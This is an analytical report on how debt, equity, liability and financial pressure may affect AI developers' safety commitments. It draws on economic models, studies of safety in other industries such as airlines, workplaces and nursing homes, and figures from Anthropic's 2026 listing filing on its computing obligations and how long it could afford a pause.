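Under the negligence rule in the last column, a company that has taken the care the law requires (here, both measures) pays nothing after an accident. This gives it a stronger incentive to take care, so it starts taking full care before it has enough money to pay for the harm.

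Equity therefore strengthens the incentive to pay for safety, contrary to the simple analogy, in which outside capital strains safety. If the company with 200 sold shares for another 200 and kept the money, it would have assets of 400 and would start paying for safety. If it borrowed the 200 instead, it would have the same assets, but its owners could still lose only 200 and would still not pay for safety.

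Still, more equity has a limited effect when the possible harm far exceeds a company's assets. If the harm in the example were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the companies that must pay for any harm would take the same care as before, although society would want them to take far more. Shavell also notes that companies may enter dangerous businesses they ought to avoid. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The negligence rule does not prevent this, because a utility that takes due care pays nothing even if it should never have built the plant. The same could apply to the decision to train a very dangerous model.

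An AI developer's shareholders may have far more to lose than the company has in the bank, because much of its value is expected future profit, which a disaster could also destroy. But they would lose that value through a court award only if the law held the developer responsible.

The argument suggests requiring a minimum level of assets from anyone who wants to do something dangerous. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) concludes that such requirements may lead companies to make better decisions about whether to take part and how careful to be, but can also keep out companies that ought to take part but have few assets. In AI, a high minimum could leave the field to a few very large developers.

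### A model of an AI supplier and its customers

These general theories describe any company. Models built for AI add details about the industry, but they mostly leave out how developers raise money.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models a single AI provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each business then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides whether to pay for additional training of its own, and competes for customers. Only the businesses bear the cost of accidents, but the provider can charge more for a safer model.

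A business's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/n^β

Here n measures the amount of safety training data, a is the cost that remains with perfect training, b is the extra cost of a model with only basic safety training, and β determines how quickly more data lowers the cost. If β is one-half, a business must quadruple the data to halve the avoidable part of the cost.

Competition leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others. The provider may spend too little, because it must share the benefits. Suppose extra training would cost the provider 10 and save each of five businesses 4. If it could recover only 40% of the total saving of 20 through higher fees, it would get back 8 and would not do the training. With ten businesses, it would recover 16 and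 would go ahead.

Making the provider liable for accidents does not always increase safety spending. If a regulator only transfers some of the businesses' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and safety spending stays the same. New liability makes each accident more expensive, which encourages safety spending. But it also raises costs, so businesses produce less and preventing accidents saves them less. Tsoy says new liability also limits the companies' ability to invest in safety by reducing their profits, but no company in the model ever runs short of money.

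The model has no debt, shares or outside investors, so it cannot predict whether a developer that raises more capital will spend less on safety. It also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the businesses are alike and that AI does not let one drive out the others. It may apply well to bad advice from a chatbot, but it is of little use for understanding the failures that the largest safety commitments are meant to prevent.

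### Where money enters models of a race

Fudenberg and Koh model a disaster that would end both developers' profits. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, while each developer can advance its capabilities at any speed up to 1. Danger arises when the leader's capabilities are ahead of safety. Whether the developers race depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous it would be to race forever, starting with capabilities and safety level.

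Whether developers race depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a developer's own progress increases its profit and β is the rate at which its rival's progress reduces it. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, developers that start level will not keep to a safe pace indefinitely. Above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, either racing or a safe pace can last, depending on what each developer expects the other to do. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to make it race.

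Development costs nothing in this model, so developers don't need to raise money. Investors could affect the outcome only through the discount rate, which measures how much less a developer values later profits. A higher rate favours racing if the danger grows as the race goes on, because the worst danger comes late and impatient owners care less about it. The example uses a discount rate of 3, in the model's own units of time, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9. Putting 7 into the same formula gives about 0.47, which is below the lower cutoff, so safe pacing is no longer possible. If the danger is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the discount rate makes no difference.

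The discount rate matters less in Gan's model of three racing labs. A lab in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, and most of that threshold comes from the contest for the commercial prize. Discounting at 3% a year accounts for only 0.0025, and another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. If investors demanded 12% a year and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise to 0.105, or by about 27%. Under a common rule that set the same pace for every lab to maximise their joint value, the same change in the discount rate would raise the threshold from 0.0025 to 0.01. Impatient investors would therefore have a much larger proportional effect on an industry that had agreed on a pace than on one that was already racing.

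Neither model explains why outside capital would make a developer more impatient. By Modigliani and Miller's reasoning, the return that investors require depends on the risk of the business, not on who funds it, so a higher discount rate would need another explanation. One possible explanation is that some investment funds must return money to their own backers within ten years.

The amount of money matters more directly in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Developers in its model divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Below that size,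 developers expect to gain from reaching AGI, while above it they expect to lose but race anyway. The model doesn't distinguish between sources of money, so $10 billion from lenders would have the same effect as $10 billion from shareholders.

In a paper on allocating computing power, Gan uses "funding" safety research to mean taking chips away from customers or from the development of stronger models. In an illustrative scenario, taking them from customers, mostly early on, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. A developer with large fixed bills would find this difficult because it would lose revenue immediately. Gan counts the services that customers lose but does not consider whether the developer could still pay its bills.

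### What changes when the money is equity

For a developer funded by shares, the theories lead to different predictions:

| Mechanism | Does it need debt? | Likely effect of raising equity and keeping the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Risk shifting | Yes, or another fixed claim | Less reason to gamble |
| Debt overhang | Yes, or another fixed claim | More reason to pay for safety |
| Reputation for quality | No, but debt can weaken or strengthen it | Usually more reason to protect it, if the company has debts |
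| Judgment-proof problem | No | More care, if the developer is liable for harm |
| Racing | No | Unclear |

Long computing contracts count as fixed claims. The 80 in the first example could be a computing bill that the developer must pay before its shareholders receive anything. The owners would have the same reason to gamble if a failed release would leave the developer unable to pay. If the developer could pay the bill even after a failed release, the contract would still magnify its gains and losses, but the owners could not shift the risk to anyone else.

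So the case that equity itself weakens safety commitments has to rest on something other than the classic theories of debt. The most likely basis is control, but even there the theory is mixed. Jensen and Meckling also studied what happens when a founder sells shares to outsiders. A founder who owns the whole company bears the full cost of anything that reduces profit, but after selling 80% of it bears only a fifth. They saw this as a problem for the new shareholders, who might end up paying for the founder's perks.

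The same reasoning applies to a founder who values safety. Suppose a delay would cost the company 10 and the founder values the delay at 3. A founder with half the shares would lose 5 by delaying, and so would release the model. After selling shares to reach a 20% stake, the founder would lose only 2 and would accept the delay. The sale would make the safety commitment easier to keep, as long as the founder still made the decision. But the other shareholders would lose 8, and if the sale gave them enough votes to replace the founder, they could insist on releasing the model.

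## Studies of debt, ownership and safety in other industries

Theory alone can't settle whether outside capital weakens safety. Older industries offer far more evidence than AI, which has too few developers to supply much. Airlines have reported accidents for decades, US employers keep injury logs, and regulators publish product recalls. Economists have matched these records with company accounts to see whether safety suffers when money is short or new owners take over.

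The results are hard to interpret because companies do not borrow at random. A company with a lot of heavy machinery can borrow easily because the machinery serves as collateral, but heavy machinery also injures people. Companies with more debt would then have more injuries even if the debt did no harm. Researchers try to account for this by following the same company over time, or by looking for a sudden change in its finances that had nothing to do with safety.

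### Debt and injuries at work

Some of the most detailed evidence is about everyday workplace injuries such as falls, strains and cuts. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US government injury records for 2002 to 2009 with the financial accounts of each workplace's parent company. The data covered 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 companies, with about 4 injuries a year per 100 workers.

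The study measured leverage as debt divided by total assets. When a company's leverage was 22 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day. For a workforce of 1,000, that is about two extra injuries a year on top of the usual 41. The effect is modest, but larger than those earlier researchers had found for safety inspections that ended in fines and for workers joining a union.

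The estimate compares each workplace with itself in other years, so a plant that is always dangerous and always in debt does not affect it. The timing is also consistent with debt leading to injuries. Injuries rose in the two years after leverage did, but had no relation to leverage in the same year or in later years. If injuries had cost companies money and forced them to borrow, leverage would have risen after injuries did.

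Even so, Cohn and Wardlaw warn that this result is not strong evidence that debt causes injuries. A plant may have changed in ways that nobody recorded. Its new managers might be careless with both money and machines, or it might be growing so fast that it needs loans and hires inexperienced workers.

The results for cash are less clear. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the relation disappeared once the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time. Perhaps well-run companies tend to have both more cash and fewer accidents. This uncertainty matters for AI because the obligations-to-cash ratio and the affordable pause both rely on cash as the buffer.

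To test more directly for cause and effect, Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 law let American companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion. In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, credit became scarce just as some companies had large debts to refinance. Between 2002 and 2008, the price of oil rose from about $25 to over $130 a barrel, so oil producers that also owned factories in other industries had more money to spend on them.

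In each case they compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Injuries generally fell when more cash came in and rose when less did, especially at companies with a lot of debt. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would cut injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test is the least reliable of the three, because the 150 workplaces that benefited belonged to only 19 companies. Still, some hidden factor is unlikely to have produced similar results in three unrelated events.

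Companies may cut safety spending first because its benefits are slow to arrive and hard to prove. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Until the explosion, that decision would have looked like a saving. The benefits of extra testing of an AI model are also hard to prove, because the harm it prevents never occurs.

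The evidence on whether debt makes workplaces more dangerous is mixed. Filer and Golbe (2003), whose work Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, found that companies with more debt broke fewer workplace safety rules. Their sample was small, and a company can make work more dangerous without breaking a rule. But theory offers some support for their result, since debt may force managers to run a company more efficiently, and a more efficient plant may also be safer. Nie and Zhao, however, found that deaths in Chinese coal mines rose with the owner's leverage.

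### When lenders gain power over a company

Evidence from workplaces casts some doubt on the theory that a covenant ruling out reckless decisions could protect the public as well as the lender. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) studied 2,049 US companies between 2000 and 2017, each with a loan that required it to keep either a minimum net worth or a minimum current ratio, which is short-term assets divided by bills due within a year.

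Covenants are useful to researchers because they set a sharp limit. If a loan requires a current ratio of at least 1.50, a company at 1.51 is in almost the same financial health as one at 1.49, but only the company at 1.49 has to negotiate with its lender. If safety gets worse at companies just below the limit but not at those just above it, the lender's new bargaining power is a likely cause.

In the year after a breach, the number of safety cases against a company rose by 22% and fines rose by 83%. The number of cases rose significantly only among companies that had no credit rating or were very highly leveraged. The effect was weaker where more workers belonged to unions.

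Chatterjee and colleagues counted enforcement actions by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, though they call these cases accidents. Some follow severe injuries, while others follow complaints or planned inspections. Workers who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs may be quicker to complain, so part of the increase could reflect more reporting rather than more danger.

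A lender can cause a company to lower its safety standards without asking it to, by charging more interest or reducing the credit available so that the company looks for savings. Earlier research cited by Chatterjee and colleagues found that companies cut about 10% of their jobs in the year after breaching a loan covenant, which may leave the remaining workers overloaded. But other research they cite found that companies spent less on research and development after a breach without producing less innovation, so some of the spending cut under pressure from lenders may have been waste.

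About 40% of companies with debt break a financial covenant at some point, usually without going bankrupt. If a covenant required an AI developer to hold a minimum amount of cash, a long safety delay could cause a breach. The lender would then want revenue, and releasing the delayed model might be the quickest way to provide it. The covenant would have warned the lender early, as intended, but the lender would have a reason to end the delay. Covenants therefore seem unlikely to protect safety commitments unless they contain conditions about safety.

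### Profit, debt and airline accidents

Airline accidents resemble the AI failures that safety commitments are meant to prevent more closely than sprains and cuts do. They are rare, sometimes deadly, and harm customers as well as staff. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 to see whether accidents became more common after a bad year for profits. The calculation had the form

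expected accidents = departures × e^(b × operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is the previous year's profit before interest and tax as a share of that year's revenue. The other factors include flight length, the airline's experience and how many of its flights were international. If b is negative, more profitable airlines have fewer accidents.

Rose estimated b at −0.969. A rise in the operating margin of 7.6 percentage points, or one standard deviation, would therefore reduce the accident rate by about 0.969 × 7.6%, or 7.4%. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The standard error is 0.537, so chance could still explain the estimate. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which makes it less likely that good managers explain both the profits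 and the safety.

The link between profit and accidents seemed to come mainly from the smaller airlines in the sample, although the accident data did not firmly establish the difference. For the largest airlines, profit had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, may supervise them more strictly.

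Rose also studied incidents, meaning hazards that did not end in serious damage or injury, at 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of operating margin came with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. For the largest airlines, higher profits came with more reports. These figures are hard to interpret because a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one. Voluntary reports of AI incidents would have the same problem, so regulators who judged developers by the number of incidents they disclosed could mistake the most open developers for the most dangerous.

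Rose's results concern profit and provide little evidence about debt. Adding interest coverage, a measure of how easily an airline can pay its interest, did little to explain either accidents or incidents. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997) studied debt more directly in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*. They found that its overall effect on safety was ambiguous, but that it was harmful for airlines in financial difficulty. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the link between leverage and accidents appeared only among airlines with negative equity, meaning that they owed more than their assets were worth. That fits the theory of risk shifting, since the owners of these airlines had little left to lose.

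Airline accidents are so rare that even a large study can easily miss an effect of an airline's finances on safety. Phillips and Sertsios (2013) instead looked at everyday service and found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and arrived on time less often. Baggage problems provide far more data than accidents, but an airline might let its baggage service decline and still maintain its engines properly.

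A later study seems to contradict Rose. Madsen examined data on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Brigham Young University reports that an accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's performance differed from its profit goal. If low profits always made airlines more dangerous, those far below their goals should have had the most accidents.

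Both findings could be true, since Rose measured the level of profit and Madsen measured its distance from a goal. An airline can miss its goal and still make money. Managers who are just short of a goal have more reason to save on maintenance or training than managers who are far short, because a small saving may be enough to reach it.

Finances may not be the main influence on airline safety. Newer research from Corvinus University found fewer accidents at airlines whose board members were more experienced, had served longer and did not hold posts elsewhere. This was true regardless of the airline's finances. Good directors may prefer to join airlines that are already safe. But if directors do affect safety, two AI developers with identical finances could treat it very differently.

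### Recalls and empty shelves

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more leverage, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Companies that had more debt falling due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls, which makes it less likely that bad management explains the whole pattern.

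A recall happens only after someone discovers a fault and the company or a regulator acts on it. Companies that are short of money have a reason to delay an expensive recall, so recall figures may miss some of the faults at indebted companies. If so, the true link between debt and dangerous products would be stronger than the recorded one.

Debt can make supermarkets run out of stock more often, even though customers can see the empty shelves. *Running on Empty* (Matsa, 2011) used the records of government staff who visit US shops to collect prices for the inflation index. The staff cannot record a price when an item is out of stock, so gaps in the records reveal how often shelves are empty. Supermarkets that borrowed heavily ran out of items 8% to 9% more often, according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5*.

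The supermarket chain Safeway took out large loans in 1986 and cut its inventory by $75 million within two years. That saved $19 million a year, but Matsa estimates that it reduced long-run profits by about $68 million because customers went elsewhere. Safeway's owners would eventually bear that loss, but the debt payments were due sooner. An AI developer with large computing bills could be tempted in the same way to release a model early, even if the damage to its reputation would cost more than the delay.

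These results are about quality rather than safety, since customers aren't injured when a shop runs out of a product like mustard. The estimate of lost profits also depends on how many customers stop coming back, which is hard to measure.

### Pressure from shareholders

AI developers raise much of their outside capital by selling shares, so evidence about shareholders may be more relevant than evidence about lenders. Listed companies in the United States report their earnings every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts beforehand. A company that falls just short of a forecast can disappoint its shareholders even if its finances are excellent.

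Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that workplace injuries were more common at companies that had just met or barely beaten analysts' forecasts. Such companies are more likely than others to have cut costs to meet the forecast, and safety spending is convenient to cut because outsiders can rarely see the reduction. In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), cited by Chatterjee and colleagues, a large proportion of managers admitted to cutting maintenance and training to reach an earnings target.

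Companies that land just above a forecast may differ from others in other ways, so the finding does not prove that forecasts cause injuries. But it resembles Madsen's result for airlines, where accidents were also most likely when profits were close to a goal. Together, the two results suggest that pressure to meet a target can reduce safety even when a company has plenty of money. None of the proposed ratios would detect that pressure, because they don't measure how close a developer is to a target. A listed AI developer would have analysts' forecasts to meet as well as any revenue targets in its funding agreements.

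Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and, usually, a lot of borrowed money, planning to sell them within several years. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that injury rates fell significantly after these buyouts, the opposite of what we would expect if debt were the main danger. They argue that once a company leaves the stock market, its managers no longer have to worry about short-term results and can concentrate on running it well.

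An improvement in safety after a buyout is hard to explain with a ratio based only on debt, because debt usually rises in a buyout. However, private equity firms choose which companies to buy, and they may pick badly run ones whose safety is easy to improve. In that case, the same debt could have a different effect at other companies.

Customers may benefit from buyouts too. *Barbarians at the Store* (2019) compared consumer goods makers that private equity firms had bought with similar companies that they hadn't. Product variety grew by 11% more at the acquired companies, and their products reached 25% more stores. These companies raised prices only slightly. But shoppers can easily judge variety and availability, so these results are not evidence about hidden dangers.

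The effect in nursing homes was much worse. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied US homes that private equity firms had bought, using the records of patients on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. They estimated that private equity ownership raised the death rate among short-stay patients by about 11%, and found that the homes employed fewer nurses. Healthier patients tended to go to these homes, so simply comparing death rates would have been misleading. The researchers instead used how far each patient lived from different nursing homes, which affects where people go but should not affect how ill they are. Strictly, the estimate applies only to patients whose choice depended on distance.

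### Why the results conflict

Researchers have offered several explanations for why financial pressure or a change of owner harms safety in some cases and not in others. Customers may be able to see the quality of what they buy, the company may have to pay for the harm, or it may have been short of cash already. The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | What happened | Could the people affected judge quality? | Did the company bear some of the cost? | Was it short of cash? |
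|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods companies after buyouts | More variety, wider availability | Yes | Yes, through sales | Unclear |
| Supermarkets after heavy borrowing | More empty shelves | Yes | Yes, but later | Often |
| Workplaces after buyouts | Fewer injuries | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Workplaces after a broken covenant | More safety cases | Partly | Yes, including fines | Often |
| Companies that just met forecasts | More injuries | Partly | Yes | Not necessarily |
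| Nursing homes after buyouts | More deaths | With difficulty | Probably very little | Unclear |

Heavy debt can lower quality even when customers can easily see the difference. Heavily indebted supermarkets, for example, had more empty shelves. Customers are better protected when they can go elsewhere. *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (Matsa, 2011) found that competition from Walmart reduced shortages by about a third, roughly four times as much as heavy borrowing increased them. Nursing home patients have much less protection because they are often too ill to compare homes, and moving is difficult.

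The same reasoning applies to parts of AI. A business can notice when a chatbot gives its customers bad advice and switch to another provider, but it cannot easily tell whether a developer has properly tested a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Competition could therefore improve the chatbot's advice while doing nothing for the testing, or even making it worse.

Having to pay for harm does not guarantee safety either. Wardlaw told Insurance Journal (2016) that workers and their employers both bear the costs of injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's injury rate came with a 6.1% fall in its value, although they could not rule out other explanations. If the estimate is roughly right, companies had good reason to prevent injuries and still cut back on safety when money was tight. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga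 and Ornstein found that airlines' share prices moved sharply after accidents, but that the losses gave airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

A shortage of cash explains the results for indebted supermarkets, companies that broke covenants and airlines with negative equity fairly well. It doesn't explain why injuries were more common at companies that had narrowly met their forecasts, many of which were presumably solvent and profitable.

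Timing may explain more of the pattern. Safeway saved money immediately and lost customers later. A manager who skips training can meet this quarter's forecast, while any resulting injury may not happen until next year. A lender that demands savings after a company breaks a covenant also brings the deadline forward, whereas leaving the stock market removes the quarterly deadline. Nursing homes need a different explanation, because an owner with plenty of time may still gain by employing fewer nurses if patients cannot judge the care and insurers pay much the same whatever its quality.

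It also seems to help if someone inside or outside the company can object. Unions weakened the effect of broken covenants, and the FAA's supervision is one possible reason profits mattered less for the largest airlines. Neither requires a company to change how it raises money. An AI developer whose staff or regulators could block a premature release might therefore keep its safety commitments under financial pressure that would make another developer break them.

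### What carries over to AI developers

In several of these studies, debt did the most damage at companies already in trouble. The clearest effects were among airlines with negative equity and among companies that had broken a covenant and were either very highly leveraged or unrated. A developer whose shares are worth many times its debts is far from that position. On this evidence, a struggling developer trying to catch up may be a greater concern than a leading one with larger bills, even though the leader's model could do more harm.

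The evidence also doesn't show a level of leverage at which companies suddenly become unsafe. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that injuries rose gradually with leverage. Negative equity, when a company owes more than it owns, is a sharper dividing line, but it would be a poor warning for an AI developer. The developer might have abandoned its safety commitments long before reaching that point.

A bigger obstacle is that these studies depended on harms that were common enough to count. Rose had 726 airline-years of data, with an average of about 1.35 accidents in each, or nearly 1,000 in total, and the main estimate was still imprecise. Six AI developers reporting their finances for ten years would provide only 60 developer-years. They might not cause a single catastrophe in that time, and one would be far too few to show whether leverage contributed.

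Researchers could instead count something more common, as Phillips and Sertsios did with mishandled baggage. For AI developers, they could count the days spent testing each model, or how often promised safety reports came out late, and see whether these changed as obligations grew. But a developer could publish its reports on time and still miss a serious danger, just as an airline could handle baggage well and neglect engine maintenance.

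The companies in these studies also bore part of the losses from the harm they caused, through lost customers, fines and less productive workers. This gave them a selfish reason to spend money on safety, and financial pressure could weaken that reason. AI developers probably also lose money from ordinary failures, such as bad legal advice or leaked customer data, so the studies should be a reasonable guide to the direction of financial pressure's effect on safety in those cases.

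These studies have less clear implications for catastrophic failures, where most of the harm would fall on outsiders. If the developer has little selfish reason to prevent such harm, financial pressure cannot reduce that reason much. Its safety commitments would depend mainly on what the people in charge value and what the law requires. Outside capital could still weaken those commitments by changing who is in charge or how much attention they pay to investors, but studies of worn valves and empty shelves provide little evidence of how often that happens.

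These studies also leave out AI developers' largest obligation, their long contracts to buy computing power. They measured debt, profits and cash flow instead. Rose's results may be the closest substitute, because airlines had more accidents after their operating margins shrank, and a fixed computing bill shrinks a developer's margin when revenue falls. How likely that is depends on how much the developer has promised to pay, when the payments are due and how quickly its revenue could fall.

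## What AI developers owe and who controls them

Anyone can now apply all three candidate measures to Anthropic, because it published its registration statement on 26 October 2026. It amended the statement at least twice before its shares began trading on 19 November. The results are only rough for OpenAI, because it remains private, and for SpaceXAI, because it belongs to a much larger company.

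### Anthropic's contracts and cash

Anthropic approached its listing with plenty of cash. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. After paying for its operations and equipment, the company had about $3.45 billion left. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and one funding round in May had raised $65 billion.

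Tully also counted seven computing contracts worth a total of $630 billion. About 70% of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the computers. Its obligations-to-cash ratio was therefore

$441 billion ÷ $122 billion = 3.6

Cancellation terms differ greatly between suppliers. Zinner explains that Anthropic can leave its contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, a rival developer that rents out some of its computing power, but from early 2027 either company can end those contracts with 90 days' notice. The SpaceXAI contracts probably make up most of the 30% that Anthropic can cancel.

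Published totals for all of Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing. Reporters added up the contracts themselves and included different ones. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, a Reuters story, relied on an earlier confidential draft. Anthropic published its own total on 2 November and raised it eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

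| Total | What it covers | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing only | Kahn |
| At least $518 billion | Spending with six partners over a decade, from the confidential draft | KSL |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and chip leases | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the 2 November amendment | Rijo |
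| $900.9 billion | The same, in the 10 November amendment | EconoTimes |

The November totals include both leases on facilities that have not opened yet and new commitments. Rijo found that Anthropic's minimum payment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first two versions of the filing.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that the 2 November total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price. The total also includes $213.8 billion from contracts that Anthropic or a supplier may still be able to end, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding money and a site.

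Subtracting that $213.8 billion leaves about $682 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts Anthropic's liquidity on 30 September at $146.6 billion, which includes money it could borrow under an unused credit line. The ratio of the $682 billion to liquidity is at least 4.6, and it is higher if the credit line is excluded.

The true figure might be closer to 4, because the $682 billion may include SpaceXAI payments that Anthropic could avoid by giving notice in 2027. The SpaceXAI contracts will soon cost about $3.1 billion a month, so they can't be among the uncertain payments, of which only $4.3 billion fall due within a year.

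The listing then changed the ratio again. It raised $81.3 billion, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also planned a separate sale of $26 billion in shares to selected investors. But existing shareholders were also selling in the listing, and Anthropic receives nothing from their sales. Its ratio fell to about 2.7 if it received the whole $107.3 billion, but was still about 4 if it received only the $26 billion.

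A regulator who capped the ratio at 3 might have found Anthropic over the limit in October and under it in late November, although its obligations had grown. If the regulator had counted only payments due in the next 12 months, $70.7 billion, the ratio would have been about 0.5 even before the listing. Any limit would need precise definitions of obligations and cash, and developers would have a reason to sign contracts that fell just outside the definition of obligations.

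### Why the debt-to-equity ratio misleads

Anthropic's debt-to-equity ratio would be even less informative. Its convertible notes counted as liabilities that grew with the company's value, but most of that growth never appeared among its assets.

A developer's debt-to-equity ratio can change even if it neither borrows nor repays any cash. Suppose its accounts show assets of 100 and convertible notes worth 20, which leaves equity of 80 and a ratio of 0.25. Investors then decide that its shares are worth three times as much. The notes convert into a fixed number of shares, so they are now worth 60, equity falls to 40 and the ratio rises to 1.5. When the notes become shares, the debt disappears, equity rises to 100 and the ratio drops to zero.

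Tully calculates that excluding this effect and other non-cash items, such as pay in shares, turns Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss for the first half of 2026 into an operating profit of $1.62 billion. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter also came from the notes.

A small part of the notes is similar to debt. Zinner reports that Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic because converting them would have taken its stake above an agreed 12% limit. When the loans fall due, Anthropic may have to repay them in cash, or Amazon can subtract them from what it owes Anthropic for other services. A useful debt ratio would include these loans and exclude the notes that were certain to convert.

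### How long Anthropic could afford to pause

The affordable pause is harder to calculate because it depends on the future. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- Anthropic stops releasing new models on 1 October 2026 but keeps selling its existing ones.
- It starts with liquidity of $146.6 billion and raises no more money.
- It pays every computing commitment on schedule. EconoTimes gives $70.7 billion for the first year and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Spread evenly within each period, that is $5.9 billion a month at first and $9.8 billion a month from October 2027.
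- Its other cash costs are $1.5 billion a month. In the second quarter, its costs apart from computing, share-based pay and donations came to roughly $1.3 billion a month, and they have probably grown since.
- Its revenue starts at $5.65 billion a month, the average for the third quarter.

| What happens during the pause | Months until the money runs out |
|---|---|
| Revenue stays level | 34 |
| Revenue falls by 5% a month | 24 |
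| Revenue falls by 10% a month | 22 |
| Revenue stays level and Anthropic leaves the SpaceXAI contracts in mid-2027 | 47 |
| Revenue falls by 5% a month, but Anthropic also has $107.3 billion from the listing and placement | 35 |

On these estimates, Anthropic could afford the delay that a safety commitment is likely to require. Six months without new models would use up about $10 billion if revenue stayed level and $14 billion if it fell by 5% a month, which is no more than a tenth of its liquidity. A shortage of cash would therefore be a poor explanation if Anthropic broke a commitment in late 2026 rather than accept such a delay.

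Anthropic's financial position looks less comfortable from October 2027, when its average monthly costs in this calculation rise to about $11.3 billion. The company would need twice its revenue from the third quarter of 2026 to cover them without drawing on its savings. Revenue grew by 47% in that quarter, so two more quarters of the same growth would be enough. But growth had already slowed from 144% the quarter before, and a long pause could stop it.

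Anthropic's customers have made far weaker promises than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn. As of June, its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A developer with no new models to offer might have to discount its old ones more heavily.

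Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this dilemma at a conference in December 2025. Developers must reserve computing power years before they know how much they can sell. If they reserve too little, customers may go to competitors, and if they reserve too much, they may be unable to pay. EconoTimes reports that Amodei planned around a pessimistic forecast, close to the tenth percentile, which the company expected to beat about nine times out of ten. This should protect Anthropic against weak demand. It would also cover the losses from a safety delay, but only if the delay cost no more revenue than the forecast allowed for.

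The table may understate what Anthropic could afford. The company pays its three big cloud suppliers only as they deliver capacity, so late construction would postpone some of its bills. It could also use chips freed from research to serve more customers, or sell more shares. The market valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Selling new shares worth 1% of that would raise $17.5 billion, enough to cover about three months of the shortfall expected from late 2027 if revenue stayed level. But the share price would probably fall if investors learned that no new model was coming, and Anthropic might lose access to the credit line at the same time.

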